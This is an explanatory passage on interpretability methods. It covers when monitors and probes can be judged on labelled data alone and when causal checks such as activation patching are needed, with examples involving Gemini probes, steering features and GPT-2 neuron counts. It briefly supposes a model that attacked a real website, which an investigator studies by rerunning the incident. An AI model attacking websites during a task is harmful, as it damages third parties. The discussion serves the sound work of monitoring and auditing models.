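A monitor often doesn't need a causal test. If its developers have labelled examples from real use, they can measure what they need to know, which is how many attacks it misses and how many false alarms it raises. In Gemini, tests on long prompts revealed that probes failed on them, and better probe designs reduced the failure without anyone having to show that the model used the probed direction. For a monitor, money is usually better spent on more varied test data than on patching.

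The check is more useful to someone who is about to change the model, because predictive accuracy and a sensible description are both poor guides to what a change will do. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five learned features in which the features had similar-looking descriptions but only one had a steering effect on the given prompt. In the group for "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all looked related to blue. The researchers chose these groups to illustrate the problem, so the groups don't show how common it is. But testing five candidates takes only a few runs, and choosing the wrong one could waste all the work that follows.

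Methods that need less compute can also narrow down which neurons to patch. Suppose a researcher uses attribution patching to select 50 neurons in GPT-2 small, then adds 300 random ones to look for effects it missed. Patching these 350 neurons in both directions takes 700 runs per pair of prompts, less than 1% of the 73,728 needed to patch every neuron.

A fuller check is justified when a mistake would be serious and ordinary tests can't reveal it. A developer who says a model no longer contains hazardous knowledge is also making a claim about prompts nobody has tried. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real website may have only one incident to study and no labelled examples to train a probe on. The investigator can instead rerun the incident with one instruction removed, or with one component's activation replaced, and see whether the model still attacks.
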